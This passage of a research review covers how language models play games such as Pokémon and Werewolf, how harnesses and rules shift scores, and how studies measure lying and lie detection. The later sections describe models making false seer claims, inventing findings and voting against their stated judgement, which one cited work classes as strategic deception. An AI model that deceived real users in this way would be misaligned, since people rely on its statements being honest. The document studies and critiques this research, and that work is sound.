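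A score in such a test therefore depends on persistence as well as skill, and a reader can't separate the two without knowing how each run ended. The harness may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra stopped early, because it ran in Codex while the other three ran in Claude Code. Prompting GPT-6 Astra to continue whenever it stopped before time ran out would show how many more points it could have scored.

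### Puzzle games with parts switched on and off

Experiments in simpler games separate sight from planning more cleanly. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests 13 models on six games with and without a harness. The harness's perception module turns the picture into text, and its memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from past mistakes. Without the harness, 60% of the runs did better than random play, and with it 86.7% did.

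In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The perception module lists the positions, such as "Box at (2,3)", but leaves the solution to the model. These are average scores over three runs:

| Model | Picture only | With memory | With the board as text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
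| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This supports the reading that a harness can reveal planning ability a model already has. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini improved sharply when they were given text with the boxes' positions, even though it didn't tell them where to push. GPT-4o still scored zero with the same text, so seeing the board was not its only problem.

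In the number game 2048, the memory module raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0. Random play scores 100.4, so GPT-4o played worse than chance without the module and only slightly better than chance with it. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, wrote the lessons in the module, so some of the improvement may have come from o3.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Pokémon has produced the longest-running comparisons. In the main games, the player explores a world seen from above, catches creatures and wins turn-based battles to collect badges. Mostly, nothing happens until the player presses a button, so slow thinking is less of a disadvantage than in Minecraft.

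In 2025 a Gemini agent seemed far ahead of a Claude agent at Pokémon, having taken about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's roughly 215,000. But *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* points out that Gemini also received a text version of the map. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, adds that the agent had data from the game's memory, separate Gemini instances for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles, and another that critiqued its play every 25 turns.

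The model also matters when the harness stays fixed. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in Pokémon Crystal in about half the turns that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns on one lighthouse because it kept acting on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits in the floor at first, then tried stepping into one and found the way through.

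The same study also varied the harness for each of three Gemini models in Pokémon Emerald. The minimal harness gave the model screenshots, a text map of the visible area and control of the buttons. With the self-written harness, the model regularly reviewed its own play and rewrote its prompt, memory and helper programs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of the milestones up to the third badge with the minimal harness, for $215, and 100% with the self-written one, for $130. Flash-Lite, the smallest model, reached 20% with the minimal harness and between 3% and 13% with the self-written one, apparently because it was too weak to write or use its own tools well. Letting a model rewrite its harness can therefore save money with a strong model but make a weak one play worse. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that the benefit of a harness feature depended on the model. Access to saved notes improved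 Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

The minimal harness included the text map, which may account for much of the difference between its results and those of an earlier test of Pokémon Emerald. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models without a harness completed effectively 0% of a much shorter route, up to the first badge. Models in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code also lost track of their progress, while the same models finished the route with a harness built for the game. In the 2025 benchmark *Orak*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 on Pokémon Red from text, and adding screenshots did not change its score.

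Claude's progress in Pokémon Red shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model failed to see something or failed to reason about it. Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck for months in a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Claude Opus 4.7 got through the cave and finished the game in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the success mainly to better vision. A viewer replied that Opus 4.6 could see the switch but often dismissed it as "floor decoration", which would make the failure largely one of reasoning. The harness had also changed. Opus 4.7 could zoom in, store screenshots and press more buttons per turn, but it no longer had a second Claude as a critic. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.6 with the new harness, so both explanations remain open.

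In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, although earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. This suggests that some of the help in earlier harnesses had made up for weak vision. But Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes a similar harness with one tool for pressing buttons and another for writing notes. Playing a Chinese translation of the game, the model won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

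After qingze had stripped the harness down, the prompt for that run told the model to trust only the screen and its notes, not its memory of Pokémon. Yet the logs show that 141 turns before it received a package called Oak's Parcel, the model had already written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Removing the map and the navigation tools tests whether a model can see and steer for itself, but the model still has the walkthroughs it read in training, so the plan it follows may be a remembered one.

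## How language models play Werewolf, and what a win rate means

Everything a player learns or does in Werewolf can be written as text, so the problems of perception and control that complicate results from Minecraft and Pokémon hardly arise. A Werewolf score is still hard to judge, because an agent wins or loses with its team, its opponents may lie well or badly, and the rules can heavily favour one side.

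### One turn at the table

Zelai Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, describe a typical setup. Seven agents play two werewolves, a seer, a doctor (another name for the guard) and three villagers. A program deals the roles and tells each agent only its own, except that the werewolves also learn who their partner is. The game then repeats these steps:

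1. At night, the program sends the werewolves, the seer and the doctor a list of permitted targets. Each model replies with its reasoning and one choice, such as saving player 2.
2. In the morning, the program announces who died.
3. Each survivor speaks once. The reply has two parts: reasoning, which stays private, and a statement, which the program passes on to everyone.
4. The survivors vote or abstain, and the program removes the player with the most votes.
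5. The program adds the statements and votes to every agent's record. The seer's record also holds its findings, and the werewolves' records hold their night choices.

Private reasoning lets an agent bluff in its public statements, but weaker models don't always keep the two apart. Some werewolf agents reasoned as a werewolf and then told the other players that they were one. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) splits the turn further. The agent first produces a formal statement of what to convey, and the same model then puts it into words. The other players see only the words, but the game record also includes the formal statement.

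### What random votes would score

Suppose two werewolves face five villagers without special roles, the game starts with a night, and each vote removes a player at random. The werewolves kill one villager, which leaves six players, so the first vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/6. If it misses, two werewolves and three villagers remain, the next night makes the sides equal, and the werewolves win. If it hits, one werewolf and four villagers remain, and after the next night the village must find one werewolf among four players. A second miss also loses the game. The village's chance baseline is therefore

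$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{12}\approx 8\%$$

One more villager nearly triples it. With eight players the village gets up to three votes and can afford one miss:

$$\frac{2}{7}\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\right)+\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{8}{35}\approx 23\%$$

The first term covers games in which the first vote removes a werewolf, and the second covers games in which it doesn't. The figure is also 23% for seven-player games that start with a day, because an eight-player game reaches the same position after its first night.

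The baseline also affects how to interpret a werewolf win rate. In the seven-player game, werewolves would win 92% of the time against a village that votes at random, so a werewolf team that wins 70% of its games is facing a village that does much better than chance.

Zelai Xu and colleagues came close to measuring the baseline when they kept the village agents silent during discussions. Five kinds of agent won only 4% to 6% of their games this way, even with a seer and a doctor, compared with 16% to 30% when they could speak. The silent villages probably fell below 8% because werewolves know each other and don't vote at random.

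The result also depends on the voting rule. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) simulated 100,000 eight-player games without any exchange of information, and the village won only 1.2% of them. Their rules require a majority to remove a player. Scattered votes seldom produce one, which probably explains most of the gap to 23%. When the simulated seer announced every werewolf it found and everyone believed it, the village won every game.

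### Memory and advice without training

In 2023, Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues built agents that used GPT-3.5 without further training. Before an agent speaks, the model picks five questions from a list the researchers wrote and adds two of its own. A search program finds messages in the agent's memory relevant to each question, and the model answers the questions and condenses the answers into a summary of the situation. The list matters because, without it, the model generated much the same questions whatever its role.

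The lessons from past games are based on a simple score. If a game lasted $T$ days, every statement by a winner gets $1000-T$ points and every statement by a loser gets $T$. In a new game, the harness retrieves statements from similar situations, treats the one with the lowest score as a bad example and those near the middle as probably good ones, and prompts the model to explain how they differ. Some of the resulting advice was empty, such as "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis".

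The researchers ran 50 games with each amount of experience. Lessons from 10 or 20 earlier games raised the village's win rate, lessons from 30 hardly changed it, and lessons from 40 raised it slightly. Chance could produce this uneven pattern, since a win rate near 30% measured over 50 games is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The score is also crude, because it rewards a foolish remark whenever the speaker's side wins. The model made every decision during play, but people wrote the question list and the rules for what it remembered and what counted as a success.

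### Letting training choose

Zelai Xu and colleagues started with an experiment in which they asked GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then play. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but it still clearly favoured rock, which made its play predictable.

Their Werewolf agent therefore uses a small, separate network to make the final choice. The language model first writes down each player's probable role, the evidence for it, and a rating of the player's reliability from 1 to 10. Code then labels the statements of players rated above 6 as potential truths and the rest as potential deceptions. The language model proposes three different actions or speeches, and the network picks one.

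The network trained by reinforcement learning, playing with and against earlier versions of itself and six prompted agents with fixed styles, such as a werewolf who quietly follows the others. It earned 100 points for a win and a few more for useful actions, such as voting for a werewolf.

Removing the parts one after another gave these win rates against the complete agent:

| Version | As the village | As the werewolves |
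|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 30% | 70% |
| The model picks from its own three proposals | 23% | 61% |
| The model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |
| No list of probable roles either | 16% | 54% |

The model did hardly better when it chose among its own proposals than when it made only one, so it seems to be weak at choosing. If each figure rests on 100 games, as in the researchers' main tournament, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 16% and 30% about once in sixty experiments. The network adds seven points to the village's win rate, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four. But the network's contribution is probably real, because the network was trained on GPT-3.5's proposals and also helped three other models without retraining, and it raised GPT-4's village win rate from 23% to 35%.

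The team also recruited 160 people. Playing with six humans, the agent won 36% of its games on the village side and 67% as a werewolf. A person in the same seat won 38% and 66%, and an agent without the network won 29% and 54%. Zelai Xu and colleagues call the full agent's performance human-level. Each figure comes from 100 games, which is enough to rule out a large gap between the agent and these recruits. But the other six players also affected every result, and nobody tested the agent against experts.

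Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, took more decisions away from the language model. Their nine-player agent has three parts:

- The Listener, a language model, summarizes each speech and fills in a table of what it claims about every player.
- The Thinker, a network that doesn't use language, reads these tables. It chooses the night action and the vote, and fills in a similar table with the points that the agent's own speech should make.
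- The Presenter, a language model, turns that table into a speech. Code runs the speech back through the Listener and asks for a new one if the two tables don't match.

The Thinker learned first by imitating people in 18,800 recorded games from an online platform, and then by playing against versions of itself. The language model only interprets and phrases speeches. On 300 recorded games, the Thinker identified werewolves nearly as often as the human players did and more often than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It also improved as a game went on, while the two GPT models tended to get worse as the number of speeches grew. The test games came from the same collection as the training data, so the Thinker had the advantage of having learned from that platform's players.

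A third approach trains the language model itself. Reinforcement learning and similar methods work best with a limited list of moves, and the number of possible speeches has no limit. Zelai Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore reduced the speeches to a short list:

1. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, plays against itself and proposes several different speeches at each turn.
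2. A program converts the speeches into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and sorts them into groups for each role. One group might hold speeches that claim to be the seer.
3. Each group counts as one move in a simplified game, which the researchers solve with counterfactual regret minimization, a method known from poker programs.
4. They fine-tune the model to prefer speeches from the groups that the solution favours, and start again.

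The method keeps a running total for each move $a$ of how much better the player would have done with it:

$$R_t(a)=R_{t-1}(a)+u(\text{with } a)-u(\text{current strategy})$$

If claiming to be the seer would win 40% of the time and the current mixture of moves wins 30%, the total for that claim rises by 0.1, and the player makes the claim more often. (Zelai Xu, Gu and colleagues write that their fine-tuning prefers speeches with lower totals, which is the reverse of what the formula implies and may be a slip.)

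Over three rounds, the model's win rate against the final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the village. In the first round, one group of werewolf speeches revealed that the speaker was a werewolf. That group was later replaced by speeches in which werewolves falsely claimed to be the seer and invented findings.

During games, the language model again chooses its own words, but training has changed which ones it tends to choose. The new agent didn't clearly beat the 2023 agent with the separate network, which won 69% as the werewolves and 25% as the village against the same opponent. The gaps of four and two points are far too small to show which agent is better after 100 games.

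### Deciding when to speak

In most of these games the program sets the speaking order, but Bailis and colleagues let agents bid to speak. Before each remark, every agent bids from 0 ("I would like to observe and listen for now") to 4, which is for an agent that someone has addressed directly. The highest bidder speaks, ties favour players the last speaker mentioned, and the debate ends after eight remarks. The model chooses its bids, words, votes and night targets and writes its own summary of each debate, with no training involved.

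Early in a debate most agents bid 0, but about 40% of the bids from players who had just been mentioned were 4. In one game, after the seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger, both werewolves bid 4 and everyone else bid 0 or 2, so the bids alone would have been enough to identify the pair. When GPT-4 played Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.1 times a round, compared with 1.8 for Gemini's. Gemini's villagers often found GPT-4's long, formal remarks suspicious.

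Timing matters most for the seer. GPT-4's seers waited longest before revealing anything, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's often spoke in the first round. When a seer exposed a werewolf, the village voted that player out 91% of the time if the seer was GPT-4o and never if it was Gemini Flash. These figures come from few games, but they measure whether an agent can get others to believe a true statement, which a win rate doesn't show. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) continues this work with agents that use private thoughts to decide when to speak.

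Each pair of models played only ten games, and each model played five against itself. Bailis and colleagues call the game relatively balanced because, for every model but one, the village won two or three of the five games the model played against itself (40% to 60%). But a village with a true win rate of 75% would also win two or three games out of five more than a third of the time.

### Habits that opponents can exploit

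Untrained models play Werewolf with habits that have little to do with the situation. On the first night the werewolves know nothing about the other players, so they do best to choose a victim at random. The untrained agent in the 2023 study by Zelai Xu and colleagues tended to kill Player 0, and a doctor who always protected Player 0 could have exploited this. When two players claimed to be the seer, at least one of them had to be lying, but the untrained agent abstained from the vote 69% of the time. The trained network spread its first kills almost evenly among the other players and abstained much less.

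Earlier research found that models tend to pick the first or last name on a list, so Bailis and colleagues shuffle the names in every prompt. In case some names attract suspicion, the researchers also draw the players' names at random from a pool of 17. Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues replaced role words such as "werewolf" with unrelated ones like "pretty girl". The agents still bluffed and built alliances, so these strategies don't depend on the role words, though the models may still have recognized the game from its rules.

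In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), eight students who played with language models all said the models were easy to spot because they kept urging others to share information instead of analysing the game. The models also accused a player of staying silent before that player's turn to speak. Wu and colleagues found that their werewolves fooled other agents more easily than they fooled people, who became suspicious when, for example, several players voted for Player 3 in unison.

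### The same agent at different tables

Wu and colleagues ran their fine-tuned agent, which uses the Thinker and a small language model, in three sets of about 600 games. The rules and the agent stayed the same, and only the other agents at the table changed:

| Other agents at the table | All roles | As a plain villager | As the seer | As a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 39.1% | 38.8% | 74.4% |
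| Built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 45.9% | 32.4% | 29.1% | 78.0% |
| Built on GPT-4 | 43.1% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 81.4% |

As a villager, the same agent won 39% of its games with one group of players and 24% with another. It did better as a werewolf when the other agents were built on GPT-4, so stronger models did not always make the game harder. Wu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 without the Thinker was cautious about accusing and voting against anyone. Such players are easy opponents for a werewolf and poor teammates for a villager.

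How researchers average the two sides matters as well. The complete agent of Zelai Xu and colleagues won 30% as the village and 70% as the werewolves against copies of itself, which they average to 50%. In a random seat, an agent is a werewolf in only two games out of seven, and the same agent would win

$$\frac{5}{7}\times 30\%+\frac{2}{7}\times 70\%\approx 41\%$$

A model that happened to draw more werewolf roles would have a higher overall win rate without playing any better. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting a model's win rates on the good side and the wolf side separately, alongside its overall rate.

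Small rule changes can move the figure as much as a better agent can. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a platform on Google's competition site Kaggle where models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf. Their Werewolf game has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. To balance it, they had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats, 500 times under each set of rules:

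| Rules | Village win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard: the doctor may protect anyone, and a tied vote removes one of the tied players at random | 73.4% |
| The doctor may not protect itself | 72.4% |
| Also, the order of speaking and voting is fixed, and a tie removes nobody | 60.6% |
| Also, the order rotates, and the doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row | 56.7% |

Each figure is uncertain by about four points. The village's win rate fell by 17 points although the model stayed the same.

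Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted to stop a simple strategy in which the seer reveals itself at once and the doctor protects it every night. The ban on repeated protection came with the last rule change, which lowered the win rate by only four points, a drop that could be chance. Most of the shift in win rate came with the new rules for ties and speaking order. The elected sheriff in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, whose vote counts one and a half times, could also shift the odds.

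### Eight models and 31,472 games

For the Kaggle tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every model the same harness. It supplies the full history visible to the player, a description of the current task, and an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival. The model writes private reasoning and then acts. If its answers are still unreadable after several tries, it forfeits the turn.

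The main rating compares models role by role. Let $v(A, r)$ be the share of games that model $A$ won in role $r$. The rating method treats the evaluation as a game with three players. Two of them pick models $A$ and $B$, and each tries to have the better one. The third picks the role and tries to make the gap as wide as possible:

$$u_A = v(A,r)-v(B,r), \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |v(A,r)-v(B,r)|$$

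The solution of this game is a weighted mixture of models and roles, which gives more weight to roles that separate strong from weak players. A model's rating is its average lead or deficit against that mixture. A lucky run of werewolf seats therefore doesn't raise it. The researchers also calculated ordinary Elo ratings, which produced the same order:

| Model | Rating (percentage points) | Elo |
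|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | 0 |

The best model is close to zero probably because the mixture consists largely of strong models, including itself. The whole range is less than seven points, but one player among eight has limited influence on the result, so small differences may reflect larger differences in skill. Gemini 3 Pro's Elo lead of 151 over GPT-5 mini means that its side should win about 70% of the time when the two are on opposite sides. Its lead of 41 over Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to only 56%.

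Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* had already reported the two Gemini models in first and second place in January 2026. Google runs the platform and makes these models, and the researchers balanced the rules using Gemini 3 Pro's play. They have published the games and the code, so others can check the ranking. The pool contains models available in February 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones.

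The number of games matters as much as the method. The researchers drew random samples from their results and looked for cycles, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while full-size samples contained almost none. A smaller tournament can therefore easily put models of similar strength in the wrong order.

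*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament by the company Foaster in which seven models played ten matches per pair, or 210 in all. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its matches (58 of 60) and the open model GPT-oss-120B won 15% (nine of 60), a gap too wide to be luck. But each match was between two models, so a model presumably played a whole side, and its win rate can't be compared with results from mixed tables of eight.

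Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to measure skill through votes, but this didn't separate the models. About 65% of the identifications were correct whichever model made them, and nearly every model almost always voted with the successful majority. The models settled on a common target during the discussion, and a player who votes differently draws suspicion. A werewolf may therefore vote against its partner, and a villager may vote for someone other than the player it suspects, so the final vote is poor evidence of what an agent has worked out.

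*Beyond Survival* (2025) partly avoids this problem by giving models multiple-choice questions about positions from human games, such as what role a player has or how best to deceive, and using the human players' strategies as the standard. Leading models of the time fell well short of it. Other work, such as *WOLF* (2025), judges individual statements for deception instead of scoring whole games.

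## Measuring lying and lie detection in Werewolf

A werewolf might claim to be the seer and report that Player 4, really a villager, is a werewolf. If the village then votes Player 4 out and the werewolves win, the lie may have decided the game, or the other players may have already suspected Player 4 or simply followed the majority. The werewolves might even have won against a village that voted at random.

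To show that a player deceived others by lying, a researcher has to establish that the statement was false, that the speaker knew it, that the listeners believed it, and that their votes changed because of it. A researcher who ignores what the speaker knew will count a villager's honest mistake as a lie. The game program records every role, so it can check a claim about Player 4's role but not a remark like "Player 3 seems nervous". A werewolf can also mislead the others by saying something true or by keeping quiet.

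### Asking the speakers whether they lied

In *WOLF*, a benchmark from December 2025, the players label the statements themselves. Eight agents play four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each remark, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or made something up. Every other player judges the same remark and rates its suspicion $s$ from 0 to 1. The harness then updates that listener's running suspicion $D$ of the speaker:

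$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}}$$

If $D$ stands at 0.4 and the listener rates a remark at 0.9, $D$ rises to 0.75. One harmless remark rated 0.2 then lowers it to 0.37, so a liar can roughly halve the listener's suspicion by saying something innocent next.

In the main results, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but only 52% of all their judgements were correct. The developers conclude that models lie often and detect lies only moderately well.

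The labels can't support that conclusion. This is how often players in each role called their own statements deceptive:

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 48% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

Villagers labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did, though villagers have no secret role to hide. The developers explain that villagers admitted to hedging and to leaving things out from caution. The label therefore seems to measure how guarded a remark is rather than whether it is a lie. The doctor, who is on the village's side, drew the most suspicion.

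The listeners' precision means little because the speaker had labelled the statement deceptive in 72% of the 1,711 judgements. Accusations made at random would be right 72% of the time. A listener who called every statement deceptive would get 72% of all judgements right, far more than the actual listeners did.

The published figures also conflict with one another. The 31% for werewolves doesn't match the 76% in the table. The benchmark's summary gives a total of 7,320 statements, but the role table covers 324. The developers write that listeners miss omissions but notice fabrications, yet in their data listeners flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of fabrications. They also don't name the model that played. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of a game in which players secretly choose which piece is royal, points out that self-reported honesty is a weaker standard than a logged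 fact. Asking listeners after every remark is still useful, and researchers could also check claims about roles against the game's record.

### One villager and two stories

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, use a game called Mini-Mafia, in which the truth is known in advance. It has a mafioso (the werewolf), a detective (the seer) and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills a random villager at night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice, in at most 200 characters, and then vote in secret. The detective and the mafioso can be expected to vote for each other, so the surviving villager decides the game and would be right half the time by guessing at random.

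Each role now depends on one skill. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to disclose what it knows, and the villager has to detect the liar. Costa and Vicente predict the mafioso's probability of winning, $p$, from one number for each skill:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

Here $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing, and $v$ is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between $m$ and $d$. If $d$ exceeds $m$ by 0.6, the mafioso wins 35% of games when $v=1$ and 23% when $v=2$. When $v=0$, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half the games.

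The researchers fitted these numbers for ten models from 14,000 games and tested the formula on combinations of models they had held back. Its squared error was 77% lower than that of always predicting 50%. That is a weak baseline, since the mafioso won only 35% of all games. Always predicting 35% would cut the error by about 68%, and the formula's error is about a quarter lower still.

The differences between models are large and don't follow model size. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini picked the right player 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, no better than chance. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed its finding in the first round in 99.8% of games. In 69.9% of games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its finding as the detective, so the villager often had no true account to believe.

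One published game suggests that the villager's vote doesn't always reflect its judgement. GPT-5 Mini, playing the detective Diana, announced that Bob was the mafioso, and Bob called the claim "suspiciously convenient". Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, told the others that it was leaning toward believing Diana, then voted against her. Its low score may therefore come partly from votes that don't match its judgement.

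Speaking order and players' names also affected win rates, though neither is related to the truth. Detectives who spoke last won 7.1 percentage points more often than average, and mafiosi who spoke last won 6.0 points more often. Players called Bob won 2.2 points more often than players called Diana.

A vote comes at the end of a discussion, so it doesn't show which remark changed anyone's mind. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual remarks changed listeners' beliefs. They took 1,224 accusations and milder suspicions from 200 seven-player games and put 40 open-weight models in the place of a villager-side listener. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), read the message, and reported how its belief had shifted.

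A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points on average when the accuser was on the village side and by 0.74 when the accuser was a werewolf. When the listener already trusted the accuser, there was almost no difference (0.94 and 0.96). Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to consider that a trusted speaker may be lying. But a listener who trusts a well-disguised werewolf has no way of knowing at that moment that it is lying, and any mistake came earlier, when the listener began to trust it.

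The result was clearer when the listener distrusted the accuser. If that accuser was a werewolf, the smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, still moved 0.30 points toward suspecting the accused. Models with 30 billion or more moved 0.12 points the other way and became more suspicious of the accuser. Larger models thus took the source into account, at least when they already had doubts. The researchers gave each model its earlier rating before asking for the shift, which may have influenced the answer. They tested no leading commercial models.

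### Comparing models with strong human players

*Beyond Survival* takes its questions from WereBench, a collection of human games from the televised Werewolf show *Panda Kill*. The collection covers more than 100 hours of the show, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. The researchers turned decisive moments for the most valuable player on the winning side into questions with nine options, where the correct option paraphrases what that player did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and the wrong options, some of which it found by working out the best move if an important clue were missing. People then checked the results.

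In one question, the model is a werewolf posing as the guard. The correct answer is to hint that a partner should expose itself and so end the day, while publicly naming the two remaining players with special roles. To make the hint clear to its partner but not to the village, the werewolf has to keep track of what each of them knows.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the human player's choice, for five of the 15 models:

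| Model | Inferring roles | Deception | Persuasive statements | Weighing alternatives | Average of all five question types | Same vote as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | 88% | 64% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% | 54% | 78% | 56% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 53% | 80% | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 50% | 79% | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | 28% | 23% | 35% | 34% | 32% | 36% |

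Random guessing would score 11% on the questions, so even GPT-5 nano did better than chance. The four stronger models recognized persuasive statements much more reliably than they handled deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because that model also wrote the questions and the wrong answers.

The researchers also rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries to test whether persuasive wording was leading the models to make bad decisions. The decisions of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by roughly 5% to 7%, but both did worse on the questions about speech, and the other four models changed little. Persuasive wording may sway some models, but the evidence is weak.

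The score measures agreement with one successful player, but another move might have been just as good, and the player may have won because of their teammates. Picking a good lie from a list is easier than inventing one and defending it against questions.

### Looking for signs of lying in the words

If lying left a mark on language, researchers could detect it without checking facts. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for such marks in 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese Werewolf games, played by 12 models with 12 players per game. A seer talks about inspections and an ordinary villager doesn't, so comparing all werewolves with the whole village would mostly pick up differences between roles. The main comparison is therefore between 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers.

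The werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty. Each difference is only about one extra match with the researchers' word list per 1,400 words. Since the platform cuts off each speech at 240 characters, these differences are too small to identify a liar from one speech.

The largest difference in rank was in words of emotional emphasis, and it came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference shrank from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002. The word list counted it as emotion when one werewolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". The counts hardly agreed with the emotion that human readers perceived in the same speeches.

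Three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 speeches on scales from 0 to 3. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at excessive length and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Five language models correctly identified a speaker's side from a single speech 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Cui and colleagues warn against treating any of this as lie detection. They didn't check whether any of the speeches were true. They chose the rating scales after seeing earlier results, and nobody has validated the scales as signs of lying in language models. They also had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether the patterns are specific to models. One control shows how easily a detector can mislead. A simple text classifier separated werewolves from plain villagers with 88% accuracy, but it separated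 plain villagers from seers, witches and other special roles on their own side with 90% accuracy.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4 Turbo read whole transcripts and name the two mafia players. It found at least one of them in 52% of transcripts from GPT-4o's games and 59% of those from human games. The paper concludes that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. But the gap could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for the paper's counting each game several times, at successive days. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the humans' averaged six, so the detector was judging very different material. The study also defines everything a mafia player writes as a lie, a problem that Cui and colleagues tried to avoid.

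### Social reasoning or an assigned part

Researchers disagree about what these lies reveal. On one reading, they show social reasoning, because the model must keep track of who knows what to make a false claim that fits what every listener has seen. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception in language models, lists the fabrications and omissions in WOLF under strategic deception. On the other reading, the model lies because the prompt assigns it a role that calls for lying, and it draws on the many recorded games in its training data for what to say. The Mini-Mafia prompt instructs every player to help its team win, "whether through persuasion, deduction, deception, or careful timing". Cui and colleagues describe werewolf speech in a similar way, as communication that the role prescribes.

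The dispute mixes a question about ability with one about intent. An actor in an improvised play follows an assigned part but still has to remember what the other characters know. Similarly, if a model tailors its lies to its listeners, that is evidence of social reasoning even when the prompt told it to lie, but it is not evidence that the model would lie without such a prompt. Three kinds of experiment bear on the dispute.

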